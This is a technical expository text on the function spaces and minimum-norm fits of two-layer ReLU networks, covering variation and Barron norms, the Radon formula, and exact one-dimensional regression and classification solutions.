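The variation norm is also a gauge. The pins are again the neurons and their negatives, but each pin is now a whole function instead of a list of $n$ outputs. The region inside the rubber band is the closed convex hull, which contains the finite weighted averages of pins and their limits. To see that the two definitions agree, take a measure with total variation $t>0$ that produces $f$. Then $f/t$ is a weighted average of pins, possibly infinitely many, and finite averages approximate it as closely as we like, so it lies in the closed hull. Conversely, suppose $f/t$ is a limit of finite averages. Each average comes from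 a measure with total variation at most 1 on a closed and bounded set of neurons, so a subsequence of these measures converges to a measure with total variation at most 1. A neuron's output at a fixed input varies continuously with $w$ and $b$, so the limiting measure produces $f/t$.

### Why limits must be added

Finite networks do not form a complete space, which is one that contains the limit of every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other. If we add neurons one at a time, with outgoing weights $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18,\dots$ and creases in different places, the resulting networks get arbitrarily close to each other in norm. But their limit has infinitely many creases, so it is not a finite network.

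The evenly spaced networks converge to the parabola at every input but not in norm, so including the parabola requires a weaker kind of limit. Ongie and Parhi give a general construction that uses such a limit and applies to any parametric model and parameter penalty. They extend the representation cost to a new function $f$ by taking the smallest value that the costs can approach along a sequence of models converging to $f$. For two-layer ReLU networks, they take convergence to mean convergence at every input in $\mathbb{R}^d$. They leave the biases unpenalised and add an unpenalised affine term $w_0\cdot x-b_0$, known as a skip connection, to the output. Affine functions therefore have zero representation cost, which makes the cost a seminorm rather than a norm. Ongie and Parhi turn it into a norm by taking the maximum of the cost and the size of an affine part, which is determined by the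 values of $f$ at $d+1$ fixed points, and prove that the resulting space is complete.

The extension does not admit every limit of networks. The pair of neurons

$$k\left[\max(0,t+\tfrac1k)-\max(0,t)\right]$$

rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of $1/k$, so it approaches a jump as $k$ grows. Its total outgoing weight is $2k$, which grows without bound. No other sequence does better, because Ongie and Parhi show that a function of cost $R$ has, after we subtract a suitable affine function, no slope steeper than $R$.

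Limits of two-layer ReLU networks add new functions without jumps only when the width is unlimited. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (Martinet and Bungert, 2026) proves that if a sequence of two-layer networks with at most $N$ neurons converges on a bounded, connected region to a function with a locally integrable gradient, which rules out jumps, then the limit is also a network with at most $N$ neurons. The proof groups the neurons whose creases converge to the same hyperplane and shows that each group merges into at most one neuron. The result fails for networks with two hidden layers, and the paper gives a counterexample with hidden widths of 4 and 6.

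Ongie and Parhi prove that enlarging the space does not lower the minimum of the training problem. Suppose a function $f$ in the larger space fits the labels with norm $R$. By construction of the space, there is a finite network $g$ whose norm is barely above $R$ and whose outputs on the training inputs are very close to the labels. For each training input $x_i$, let $h_i$ be a network that outputs 1 at $x_i$ and 0 at the other training inputs. Subtracting $(g(x_i)-y_i)\,h_i$ from $g$ for every $i$ gives a network that fits the labels exactly, and the corrections add almost nothing to the norm because the errors are tiny.

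### At most one neuron per data point

Ongie and Parhi prove a representer theorem for minimising a loss on $n$ data points plus $\lambda$ times the cost. It states that some minimiser over the whole function space is a network with at most $n$ neurons and a skip connection. The inputs must be distinct, and they must not all lie on one hyperplane, since otherwise the data could not determine the free affine term. Training such a network with weight decay then has the same minimum as the problem over functions, provided the network has at least $n$ neurons.

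The proof starts from an arbitrary minimiser, possibly with infinitely many neurons, and holds its outputs on the training inputs fixed. After subtracting its affine part, we need to find a measure of least total variation that satisfies $n$ linear equations. This problem always has a solution with weight on at most $n$ neurons. The argument extends the Carathéodory argument of the previous section from lists of labels to functions on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$. The theorem guarantees that at least one minimiser has this form, but others may have more neurons.

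Kernel methods, a classical family of linear methods, also have a representer theorem. Their solution is a combination of $n$ functions known in advance, one for each training input. Bach points out that with the variation norm, the $n$ neurons depend on the labels as well as the inputs, and finding their directions is the hard part.

### The kernel norm

The comparison with kernels shows most clearly what the variation norm makes cheap. Choose a fixed probability distribution $\tau$ over neurons, for instance one that treats all directions alike, and build functions from a density $p$:

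$$f(x)=\int p(w,b)\,\max(0,w\cdot x-b)\,d\tau(w,b).$$

The variation norm is the smallest possible value of $\int|p|\,d\tau$, although reaching it may require a limit of densities. The kernel norm is the smallest possible value of $\left(\int p^2\,d\tau\right)^{1/2}$. In a network, we get the kernel norm by drawing a very large number of hidden neurons at random, fixing them, and training only the outgoing weights with a squared penalty.

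The average of $|p|$ never exceeds its root mean square, so the kernel norm of a function is never smaller than its variation norm. The gap is widest when a function needs only a few kinds of neuron. Suppose $p$ equals $1/q$ on a fraction $q$ of the neurons and zero on the rest. Then $\int|p|\,d\tau=1$ for every $q$, but the root mean square is $1/\sqrt q$, which is 1,000 if the function uses one neuron in a million. To single out one neuron, we must let $q$ shrink to zero, which makes the root mean square grow without bound. Bach notes that a single neuron has variation norm at most 1 but generally lies outside the kernel space.

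A cleverer choice of $\tau$, or of kernel, might seem to close the gap. But in the setting with a skip connection, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, prove that no kernel has this norm. Every kernel norm satisfies the parallelogram law,

$$\|f+g\|^2+\|f-g\|^2=2\|f\|^2+2\|g\|^2.$$

If $f$ and $g$ are two neurons with different creases, each has norm 1, and their sum and difference each have norm 2. The norm therefore violates the parallelogram law, $\|f+g\|^2 + \|f-g\|^2 = 2\|f\|^2 + 2\|g\|^2$, because the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

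A continuous range of norms lies between the two. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, study the spaces in which $\int|p|^a\,d\tau$ is finite for some power $a$ between 1 and 2. For a fixed $\tau$ these spaces are nested, growing from the kernel space at $a=2$ to the largest space at $a=1$. The paper also cites a theorem that no kernel space on an uncountable compact set contains every continuous function. The variation space also leaves out some continuous functions, such as $\sqrt{|x|}$, whose slope is unbounded near zero, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer the variation norm.

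### Adapting to a few relevant directions

Suppose a function of $d$ inputs depends on them only through $s$ linear combinations, so that $f(x)=g(V^\top x)$, where the $s$ columns of $V$ are orthonormal. Then the variation norm of $f$ is at most that of $g$, for any $d$. In a network that computes $g$, each neuron has the form $\max(0,u\cdot z-b)$ with $\|u\|=1$, where $z=V^\top x$. As a function of $x$, this neuron is $\max(0,(Vu)\cdot x-b)$, and $Vu$ also has length 1, so the same outgoing weights produce $f$.

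The same function has a large kernel norm. If $\tau$ spreads its probability over all directions in $d$ dimensions and $s<d$, the directions $f$ depends on have probability zero, so a density with a finite mean square cannot put all its weight on them. We could concentrate $\tau$ on those directions, but only if we knew them beforehand. With the variation norm we do not need to know them, because we also minimise over $\mu$. Bach calls this adaptivity, and proves that it replaces an exponential dependence on $d$ with one on $s$. A later section gives the resulting error rates.

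The relevant directions need not line up with individual input variables, because rotating the data does not change $\|w\|$. The norm also permits sharp creases in those directions. Ongie and Parhi use Donoho's term "mixed variation" for such functions, which can be irregular in only a few directions.

### Reading the norm off the function

The norm is a minimum over measures, which is hard to evaluate for a given function, but it has an explicit formula when the biases are unpenalised and the network has a skip connection. Because $\max(0,t)-\max(0,-t)=t$, two neurons that share a crease and face opposite ways differ only by an affine function. The skip connection can supply that function without adding to the norm, so we can split the weight on each crease equally between the two neurons. Ongie and colleagues show that only one such symmetrical measure produces $f$, so we can compute the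 norm by recovering that measure from $f$ and adding up its absolute weight.

The first step is to find the creases. The Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in the $d$ coordinate directions. A neuron is affine on each side of its crease, so its Laplacian is zero everywhere except on the crease itself, where it is concentrated. If the weight has a smooth density $\alpha(w,b)$, then

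$$\Delta f(x)=\int_{\|w\|=1}\alpha(w,\,w\cdot x)\,dw .$$

At each point $x$, then, the Laplacian gives the total weight of all the neurons whose creases pass through $x$.

The second step is to separate this total into the weights of individual hyperplanes. A hospital scanner poses a similar problem, since it measures the total density of tissue along many lines and must reconstruct the density at each point. The main tool in both cases is the Radon transform $\mathcal{R}$, which replaces a function of $x$ with its integrals over hyperplanes:

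$$\mathcal{R}f(w,b)=\int_{w\cdot x=b}f(x)\,dx .$$

Applying $\mathcal{R}$ directly to $\Delta f$ would give a blurred version of $\alpha$, because every hyperplane crosses many others. The filter $(-\Delta)^{(d-1)/2}$ corrects the blur by multiplying the component of $f$ at frequency $\xi$ by $\|\xi\|^{d-1}$, which strengthens fine detail. When $d$ is odd, this is the Laplacian applied $(d-1)/2$ times, up to a sign.

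Combining the Laplacian, the filter and the Radon transform gives the formula of Ongie and colleagues:

$$\|f\|_{\mathcal R}=\frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}}\left\|\mathcal{R}\,(-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2}f\right\|_{1}.$$

The outer bars denote the total absolute weight over all $(w,b)$. Ongie and Parhi derive the same formula from their general construction and call it the second-order Radon total variation. With one input, it reduces to the total change in slope, which the next section covers.

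The derivatives in the formula do not exist in the ordinary sense for a function with creases, so Ongie and colleagues define the norm by duality, much as certificates determined the gauge of a list of labels. The norm is the largest value you can get by pairing the recovered weight with a smooth test function $\psi(w,b)$ that stays between $-1$ and 1. For a single neuron $a\max(0,w\cdot x-b)$, the pairing gives $a\,\psi(w,b)$, so the norm is $|a|$, as expected.

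A network without a skip connection must build the affine part from neurons. Ongie and colleagues show that this increases the norm by at most $2\|\nabla f(\infty)\|$, where $\nabla f(\infty)$ is the average gradient of $f$ over very large spheres. The function $|x_1|+x_2$ reaches this bound. Its norm is 2 with a skip connection and 4 without one, because $x_2$ then requires the two neurons $\max(0,x_2)$ and $\max(0,-x_2)$.

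The formula applies to functions on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$, and restricting the inputs to a bounded region can change the norm. The parabola has a finite norm on $[0,1]$ but an infinite one on the whole line, where its slope is unbounded. On a bounded region, we may extend the function outside in whatever way gives the smallest norm, so the measure is harder to determine. *Tighter Sparse Approximation Bounds for ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the Radon approach on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and develops additional tools for bounded regions.

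### Ridges, bumps and pyramids

A ridge function varies in only one direction. An example is the roof $\max(0,1-|x_1|)$, which rises to a height of 1 along the line $x_1=0$ and extends indefinitely in every other direction. Three neurons produce it:

$$\max(0,x_1+1)-2\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_1-1).$$

Its norm is $1+2+1=4$ in any number of dimensions.

A bump that falls to zero in every direction needs neurons facing in every direction, and their outputs must cancel far away. Ongie and colleagues calculate the norm of the bump $(1-\|x\|^2)^2$, set to zero outside the unit ball. The norm is about 46 in three dimensions but infinite in five, where the bump is not smooth enough at its edge. In any odd dimension $d\ge3$, the bump $(1-\|x\|^2)^k$ has a finite norm exactly when $k\ge(d+1)/2$. Ongie and colleagues also prove that for odd $d$ a function has a finite norm if it and all its derivatives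 up to order $d+1$ are integrable. This condition is not necessary, since a single neuron has norm 1 but a discontinuous first derivative.

Narrow bumps have larger norms than wide ones of the same height. Shrinking a function's width by a factor $\varepsilon$ while keeping its height multiplies the norm by $1/\varepsilon$, so the three-dimensional bump squeezed to a radius of one hundredth has a norm of about 4,600. If narrow spikes had small norms, the minimum-norm perfect fit could be a spike at each training point and zero everywhere else, which would be useless for prediction.

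Now replace the roof with the pyramid

$$\max(0,\;1-|x_1|-\dots-|x_d|).$$

With two inputs, the pyramid has a diamond-shaped base and four creases running from its peak to the corners. Ongie and colleagues prove that the pyramid's norm is infinite for every $d\ge2$. The norm is infinite because these creases end instead of extending forever as a neuron's crease does.

For two inputs, we can see from the Radon formula how this leads to an infinite total. As $b$ varies with the direction $w$ fixed, the line $w\cdot x=b$ slides across the base. When it passes a corner, at $b=b_0$, it meets creases that do not continue straight on the other side. For almost every $w$, these creases add a term proportional to $1/(b-b_0)$ to the weight $\alpha(w,b)$, and the integral of $1/|b-b_0|$ around $b_0$ is infinite. Where a crease runs straight through a point, its two halves contribute terms of opposite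 sign, which cancel.

A network with one more layer computes the pyramid exactly. The first hidden layer uses $2d$ neurons to produce $|x_i|=\max(0,x_i)+\max(0,-x_i)$ for each input, and a single neuron in the second hidden layer subtracts their sum from 1 and sets negative results to zero. So adding a layer changes the pyramid's norm from infinite to finite. Ongie and Parhi prove more generally that the function space for three-layer networks is strictly larger than the one for two-layer networks.

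Ongie and colleagues show that, like the pyramid, any continuous piecewise-linear function has infinite norm if it is zero outside a bounded region and has a boundary between two pieces that is parallel to no other boundary. If a piecewise-linear function with bounded support has no such boundary, almost any small perturbation of its pieces creates one. They knew of no piecewise-linear function with bounded support and finite norm, and conjectured that a continuous piecewise-linear function has finite norm only if some finite two-layer network computes it exactly.

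Two-layer networks can approximate the pyramid even though its norm is infinite. Rounding off its edges gives a smooth function with a finite norm. But the norm must grow without limit as the rounding shrinks, since otherwise the pyramid would be a limit of functions with bounded norm and so have a finite norm itself. Ongie and colleagues left open how fast it grows. Likewise, any finite set of labels taken from the pyramid can be fitted perfectly by a function of finite norm. That function is never the pyramid itself, and its norm grows without limit as the training inputs fill the plane.

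### Variation, Barron and spectral Barron spaces

Papers on two-layer networks often call their function spaces "Barron spaces", after Andrew Barron's approximation theorems of the early 1990s, but they use the name for different spaces.

Barron's own condition concerns the waves that make up a function. The modern name for the set of functions that satisfy it is the spectral Barron space. With $\hat f(\xi)$ for the amplitude of the wave of frequency $\xi$, the norm of order $s$ is

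$$\int(1+\|\xi\|)^s\,|\hat f(\xi)|\,d\xi .$$

The newer Barron space instead contains the functions that are averages of neurons $a\max(0,w\cdot x+b)$ over some probability distribution of $(a,w,b)$. A function's Barron norm is the smallest average of $|a|(\|w\|_1+|b|)$ over all distributions that represent it. Li and colleagues prove that on a bounded region this space contains the same functions as the variation space. The norms differ because $\|w\|_1$ can be up to $\sqrt d$ times the Euclidean length of $w$ and because the Barron norm also includes the biases.

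The spectral space contains a different set of functions. Any function with a finite spectral norm of order 1 has a continuous gradient, so a single ReLU neuron with its crease inside the region is not in the space. Ongie and Parhi show that the spectral norm still fits the same general construction, with weighted waves instead of neurons as the building blocks.

| Space | Building blocks | What the norm adds up | Norm of one ReLU neuron |
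|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | neurons with $\lVert w\rVert\le1$ | absolute outgoing weights | at most 1 |
| Barron | neurons of any size | $\lvert a\rvert(\lVert w\rVert_1+\lvert b\rvert)$ | finite |
| Spectral Barron, order 1 | waves | amplitudes, weighted by frequency | infinite |
| Kernel | neurons from a fixed distribution | squared density | generally infinite |

### When the activation is not a ReLU

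For ReLU networks, rescaling determines how much a neuron adds to the norm, so a neuron that is twice as steep adds twice as much. For other activations, this contribution is not fixed, and two papers from August 2026 examine the consequences of different choices.

Berná, Falcó and Mondéjar (2026), in *Resolution-Consistent Greedy Neural Approximation on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, use the activation $\rho(t)=t/(1+t)$ for $t>0$ and zero otherwise, which levels off at 1. They compare an unweighted norm, which adds up only the outgoing weights, with a weighted norm, which first multiplies each outgoing weight by 1 plus the length of the incoming weights and bias. As $\lambda$ grows, the function $\rho(\lambda x)$ on $[-1,1]$ approaches a sharp threshold. Its unweighted norm stays at most 1, but its weighted norm lies between $\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, because the weighted norm is never smaller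 than the steepest slope. Finite networks can compute the same functions under either norm.

In *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, Lu and Zhang (2026) penalise a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ by $\varphi(\|w\|_1+|b|)$ per unit of outgoing weight, where $\varphi$ can be any positive function that never decreases and grows at least as fast as the activation. They prove that every such choice gives a complete space. If the activation is smooth and $\varphi$ grows fast enough, every function in the space has bounded derivatives up to a certain order. The same activation can therefore produce spaces of rougher or smoother functions, depending on $\varphi$.

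Neither paper derives its norm from weight decay, and the rescaling argument from the previous section does not apply to activations without the ReLU's scaling property.

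## What does a minimum-norm fit look like in one dimension?

When the input is a single number, we can read the norm of a network off its graph and work out minimum-norm fits by hand. These fits depend heavily on whether the penalty includes the biases. Many functions usually tie for the smallest norm when the biases are left out, but including them makes the minimum-norm fit unique in the settings described below.

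### The total change in slope

Suppose $f$ has kinks at $p_1<\dots<p_q$, with slope $s_0$ to the left of $p_1$ and slope $s_k$ just after $p_k$. Its total change in slope is $\sum_k|s_k-s_{k-1}|$. For a smooth function the corresponding quantity is $\int|f''(x)|\,dx$, and it is usual to write the integral in both cases. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that with unpenalised biases and no skip connection, the representation cost of $f$ is

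$$\max\left(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right),$$

where $f'(-\infty)$ and $f'(+\infty)$ are the slopes far to the left and far to the right.

The two terms arise because a neuron can face right or left. A right-facing neuron $c\max(0,x-p)$ and a left-facing neuron $c\max(0,p-x)$ both change the slope at $p$ by $c$. If the neurons at $p$ have strengths $c_R$ and $c_L$, then $c_R+c_L$ must equal the slope change $\Delta$, but this does not determine the difference $m=c_R-c_L$. Together, the two neurons add $|c_R|+|c_L|=\max(|\Delta|,|m|)$ to the norm.

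The slope far to the right is the sum of all the $c_R$, and the slope far to the left is minus the sum of all the $c_L$. The differences $m$ must therefore add up to $f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)$. If the magnitude of this sum is at most the total change in slope, we can divide the sum among the kinks so that $|m|\le|\Delta|$ at each, which adds nothing to the cost. If its magnitude is larger, the cost equals that magnitude.

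The function $|x|$ has slopes $-1$ and 1, so its norm is $\max(2,0)=2$. The straight line $f(x)=x$ has no kinks, but its end slopes add up to 2, so its norm is also 2. The second term can exceed the first only if the slope is always positive or always negative.

With a skip connection only $\int|f''|$ remains, which is the one-input case of the Radon formula of Ongie and colleagues.

### Joining the dots

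The simplest minimum-norm fit joins neighbouring data points with straight lines, or chords. Between two neighbouring points, any function through them has an average slope equal to the chord's slope, so its slope must equal the chord's somewhere, or be above it in one place and below it in another. Its slope must therefore change in total by at least as much as the chord slopes do, and the straight-line fit changes slope by exactly that amount.

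Without a skip connection, the minimum-norm fit may also have to bend at the ends of the data. For the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the straight line has norm 2, but the single neuron $\max(0,x)$ fits them with norm 1.

The five points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,6)$ curve upwards, and the chords between neighbouring points have slopes 0, 1, 2 and 3. With a skip connection and unpenalised biases, joining the points with straight lines gives a penalty of $1+1+1=3$, the sum of the changes in slope. Every convex function that passes through the points and has end slopes 0 and 3 has the same penalty, because its slope never decreases and so the changes add up to $3-0=3$ wherever they occur. Some of these functions are smooth between the data points and so have infinitely many tiny kinks. Removing the skip connection leaves the penalty at 3, because the end slopes also add up to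 3.

When several functions tie for the minimum cost, trained networks can reach different ones. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points, using a small weight decay of $10^{-5}$. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions. In one region, for example, the slope can change gradually or all at once, with the same total change.

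### What can happen between two data points

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, described all the minimum-norm fits for networks with a skip connection and unpenalised biases. At each data point except the first and last, compare the slopes of the chords on either side. The data bend upwards at that point if the slope increases and downwards if it decreases. A piecewise-linear fit has minimum norm exactly when it follows these rules:

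- Between two neighbouring points where the data bend in opposite directions, or where at least one has no bend, the fit is a straight line.
- Over a run of points where the data all bend upwards, the fit is convex. It lies on or below the chords, and on or above the extensions of the chords that lead into and out of the run.
- Over a run of points where the data all bend downwards, the picture is upside down.
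- Up to the second data point, and from the second-last one onwards, the fit is a straight line.

A minimum-norm fit must be straight between two neighbouring data points where the data bend in opposite directions, as when three successive chords have slopes 0, 1 and 0. If the middle piece were curved, it would have to be steeper than 1 somewhere in order to average 1. The slope would then rise and fall by more than it needs to, which would increase the norm. When the bends alternate in direction from each data point to the next, the only minimum-norm fit joins the points with straight lines.

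In the five-point example, the data bend upwards at $x=1$, 2 and 3. At $x=1.5$ the chord has height 0.5, and the extensions of the neighbouring chords both have height 0. Minimum-norm fits can therefore take any value from 0 to 0.5 there. At $x=2.5$ they can take any value from 1.5 to 2.

These rules also limit the error on new inputs. Suppose the labels come without noise from a target function whose values at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Then no chord is steeper than $L$. The rules keep the slope of a minimum-norm fit within the range of the nearby chord slopes, so the fit is never steeper than $L$ either. The fit and the target agree at each data point, and the gap between them grows at a rate of at most $2L$ as we move away from it. For $m$ evenly spaced inputs $x_i=i/m$, Hanin concludes that every minimum-norm fit is within $2L/m$ of the target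 everywhere on $[0,1]$. With $L=1$ and 100 points, the error is at most 0.02.

If the inputs are random, the largest gap between neighbours is usually of order $(\log m)/m$, so the bound grows by a factor of order $\log m$. For evenly spaced points, no method given only the target's values at those points and the limit on its slope can improve on $2L/m$ by more than a constant factor.

The proof uses the small norm only to limit the slope, so any fit no steeper than $L$ has the same guarantee. The proof also needs exact labels, because noisy labels at two nearby inputs can differ a lot, which makes the chord between them very steep. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2024) analyses the noisy case, which a later section covers.

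### Penalising the biases

Recall that if weight decay also applies to the biases, the neuron $\max(0,x-p)$ costs $\sqrt{1+p^2}$ instead of 1.

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, proved that with a skip connection the penalty on a function is the sum of the sizes of its slope changes, each weighted by $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ for a kink at $x$, or $\int\sqrt{1+x^2}\,|f''(x)|\,dx$. This weighting leaves fewer functions with a finite penalty. For example, a function with kinks at 2, 4, 8 and so on, and slope changes of $\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac18$ and so on, has a total slope change of 1, but its penalty is infinite because each kink adds slightly more than 1.

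The table gives the cost in each of the four cases, with $\Delta_k=s_k-s_{k-1}$.

| | Skip connection | No skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| Biases unpenalised | $\sum_k\lvert\Delta_k\rvert$ | $\max\left(\sum_k\lvert\Delta_k\rvert,\;\lvert s_0+s_q\rvert\right)$ |
| Biases penalised | $\sum_k\sqrt{1+p_k^2}\,\lvert\Delta_k\rvert$ | the same sum, plus the cost of any affine part that the neurons at the kinks cannot supply |

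In the five-point example with a skip connection, joining the dots now costs

$$\sqrt{1+1^2}+\sqrt{1+2^2}+\sqrt{1+3^2}\approx 6.813.$$

A cheaper fit has slopes 0, 1.9 and 3, with kinks at about 1.474 and 2.909. It costs about

$$1.9\sqrt{1+1.474^2}+1.1\sqrt{1+2.909^2}\approx 6.768,$$

and no other function fits the points at so low a cost.

The saving comes from merging kinks. Suppose a function has two kinks at $p$ and $p'$, with slope changes $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ of the same sign. We can replace them with a single kink whose slope change is $\Delta+\Delta'$, located at the weighted average

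$$\bar p=\frac{\Delta p+\Delta'p'}{\Delta+\Delta'}.$$

The function changes only between $p$ and $p'$. Because $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is strictly convex, its value at $\bar p$ is less than the weighted average of its values at $p$ and $p'$. The merged kink therefore adds less to the norm than the original two did together. With unpenalised biases the weight is 1 everywhere, so merging doesn't reduce the norm, which is why so many fits tie for the minimum.

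In the example, joining the data points with straight lines puts a slope change of 1 at each of 1, 2 and 3. Merging all three kinks into one at 2 would reduce the norm to $3\sqrt5\approx6.708$, but the function would then pass through $(2,0)$ and miss the data point $(2,1)$. We can instead split the kink at 2 into parts of 0.9 and 0.1. Merging the first part with the kink at 1 gives a slope change of 1.9 at $(1+0.9\cdot2)/1.9\approx1.474$. Merging the second part with the kink at 3 gives a slope change of 1.1 at $(0.1\cdot2+3)/1.1\approx2.909$. Neither merger changes the function's value at a data point.

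To find the best split, let $s$ be the slope of the middle piece. This piece must pass through $(2,1)$, so $s$ determines both kinks, and the total cost is

$$\sqrt{s^2+(2s-1)^2}+\sqrt{(3-s)^2+(7-2s)^2}.$$

The minimum is at $s=1.9$, where the cost is exactly $\sqrt{45.8}$.

The penalty depends on where the origin is, so moving all five points two units to the left changes the best middle slope to 1.5 and puts the kinks at $-2/3$ and $2/3$.

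### When the smallest norm also means the fewest kinks

Boursier and Flammarion proved that with penalised biases and a skip connection, every regression data set has exactly one minimum-norm fit. This fit has at most one kink between neighbouring data points, since two kinks that bend the same way could merge. They also showed that its slope at each data point lies between the slopes of the chords on either side. Every straight piece of the fit touches a data point, so the fit is never steeper than the steepest chord, and Hanin's error bound also holds for it.

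Often this fit also has the fewest kinks possible. In the example, the points at 0, 1 and 2 do not lie on a line, so any fit needs a kink between 0 and 2. It needs another between 2 and 4 for the same reason, and the minimum-norm fit has only these two.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that the minimum-norm fit always has as few kinks as possible unless the data contain six or more consecutive points whose chords keep bending the same way. They also gave an example of such a stretch where the fit has more kinks than necessary. Many closely spaced samples of a parabola form a stretch like this, so the theorem does not cover them. They say it is unclear whether fewer kinks help a network predict better, since existing error bounds usually depend on the norm rather than the number of neurons.

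To see the effect in training, they fitted a small data set with 200 neurons, no skip connection and a penalty strength of $10^{-3}$. When the penalty included the bias parameters, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. When the penalty left them out, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function had a gradual bend and an extra kink. With small initial weights, both penalties gave few kinks, which they attribute to an implicit bias of training that treats bias parameters like other weights.

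### Classifying points on a line

Classification constrains the function less. The labels are now 1 and $-1$, and a function fits an example if $y\,f(x)\ge1$, so its output can be arbitrarily far from zero on the correct side. Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, worked out exactly which functions fit the data with the smallest norm.

The sorted inputs form segments of consecutive inputs with the same label, and the label switches at $r$ places. Drabik and colleagues assume that $r$ is at least 3. When biases are penalised, they also assume that the first two segments lie to the left of the origin and the last two to its right. An intermediate segment is any segment except the first and last.

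With unpenalised biases, a piecewise-linear function is a minimum-norm fit exactly when it meets two conditions. First, at the two inputs on either side of each switch, its output equals the label, 1 or $-1$. Second, its kinks all lie in intermediate segments and bend the graph back towards zero, downwards where the label is 1 and upwards where it is $-1$.

If the inputs at the $k$-th switch are a distance $d_k$ apart, the slope between them is $2/d_k$ in magnitude, and it changes sign from one switch to the next. The minimum norm is therefore

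$$\sum_{k=1}^{r-1}\left(\frac{2}{d_k}+\frac{2}{d_{k+1}}\right).$$

The minimum norm depends only on the gaps between neighbouring points with opposite labels. A narrow gap makes the norm large, but points inside a run of the same label do not affect it.

With penalised biases, only one of these functions has minimum norm. Its graph follows the straight line through each switch until that line meets the line through the next switch. It has one kink in each intermediate segment, $r-1$ in all, which is the fewest that any classifier fitting the data can have. Regression differs because a data point between two kinks can prevent them from merging. In classification, merging two kinks in a segment moves the graph further from zero on the correct side, so every point there still fits.

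A skip connection does not change the set of minimum-norm classifiers in either case. With three or more switches, the function has a peak above zero and a trough below it, and the neurons at those kinks can supply the affine part without increasing the norm.

Suppose the training data are the input-label pairs $(-2,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,-1)$. The label switches between each pair of neighbouring inputs, which are 1, 2 and 1 apart, so the fit has slopes $-2$, 1 and $-2$. Its slope changes by 3 in magnitude at each of the two kinks, $-1$ and 1, and the minimum norm with unpenalised biases is 6.

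The exact form of these classifiers also reveals training data. The minimum-norm classifier in the example outputs 1 or $-1$ at the four training inputs and nowhere else. Drabik and colleagues prove that in general, outside stretches where the function is constant, the inputs where the output is 1 or $-1$ are exactly the training inputs next to the label switches. We can therefore find these training inputs from the function alone, without the network's weights.

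### Networks that get stuck

Training adjusts weights, so it could stop at a KKT point, a network that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, even though another network fits the data with a smaller norm.

Without a skip connection, the four-point example has such networks. One of them has a right-facing neuron with its kink at $-1$ and a left-facing neuron with its kink at 1, each adding 3 to the norm. Together they produce slopes of 3, 6 and 3, but the fit needs slopes of $-2$, 1 and $-2$. Two more neurons, with kinks outside the data, supply the missing slope of $-5$ and add 5 to the norm. The total is 11 instead of 6. Moving the two outer kinks further out does not change the norm, so these networks form a plateau.

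If both inner neurons face the other way, they produce slopes of $-3$, 0 and $-3$. The missing slope is now 1, and the total cost is 7, another plateau. The best network has neurons facing both ways at each kink, with strengths of magnitude 2.5 and 0.5, and needs no outer neurons.

A skip connection supplies the missing slope without adding to the penalty, so the direction a neuron faces no longer matters. Drabik and colleagues prove that every KKT point is then a global minimum, whether or not the penalty includes the biases. An earlier bound by Safran, Vardi and Lee for penalised biases allowed a KKT point to have up to $32r+67$ straight pieces. With a skip connection, the number falls to $r$.

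Penalising the biases is not enough to remove the bad KKT points. In an example with eight data points and no skip connection, a six-neuron network has kinks at $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ in the same segment. Together they add $2\sqrt5\approx4.47$ to the penalty, whereas a single kink at 0 would add 4. But the two neurons face in opposite directions, so moving their kinks together also changes the affine part of the function, which the network cannot correct without adding to the penalty.

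### A vanishing penalty is not the same as no error and least norm

The classifiers above minimise the norm among exact fits, but in practice people minimise a loss, usually the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, plus a penalty. This loss never reaches zero, so the outputs grow without limit as the penalty strength $\lambda$ approaches zero. To compare the trained function with an exact fit, Drabik and colleagues rescale it so that the smallest value of $y\,f(x)$ on the training data is 1.

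With unpenalised biases, a function that minimises the penalised loss for small $\lambda$ must also have all the kinks in each segment between the same two neighbouring inputs, possibly at the inputs themselves. If two kinks in a segment had a training input between them, moving the kinks together would push the output at that input further to the correct side of zero. This would lower the logistic loss without changing the norm, so the original function could not have minimised the penalised loss.

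The condition still holds as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With a skip connection, the rescaled limit of penalised training is always a minimum-norm fit, but never one whose kinks enclose a training input. Most minimum-norm fits therefore cannot arise as such limits, particularly when segments contain many points. Squared-error regression does not rule out fits in this way, because the tied fits have the same outputs at every training input and therefore the same loss.

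For unpenalised biases, the theorem applies when

$$\lambda\le\frac{d}{24\,(r-1)\,n\log n},$$

where $d$ is the smallest gap at a switch. For the four-point example, the limit is about 0.0038. With penalised biases the exact minimum-norm fit is already unique, so there is no choice left for the loss to make.

### Training compared with the exact minimum

The global minimum of the penalised loss can now be computed for these problems, so Drabik and colleagues could measure how close training comes to it. They generated data sets of 4 to 36 points with up to 12 label switches, and trained networks whose width was one to five times the intended number of switches. They tried every combination of penalised or unpenalised biases, with or without a skip connection, for 6,000 runs in total. Each run took 20 million full-batch steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

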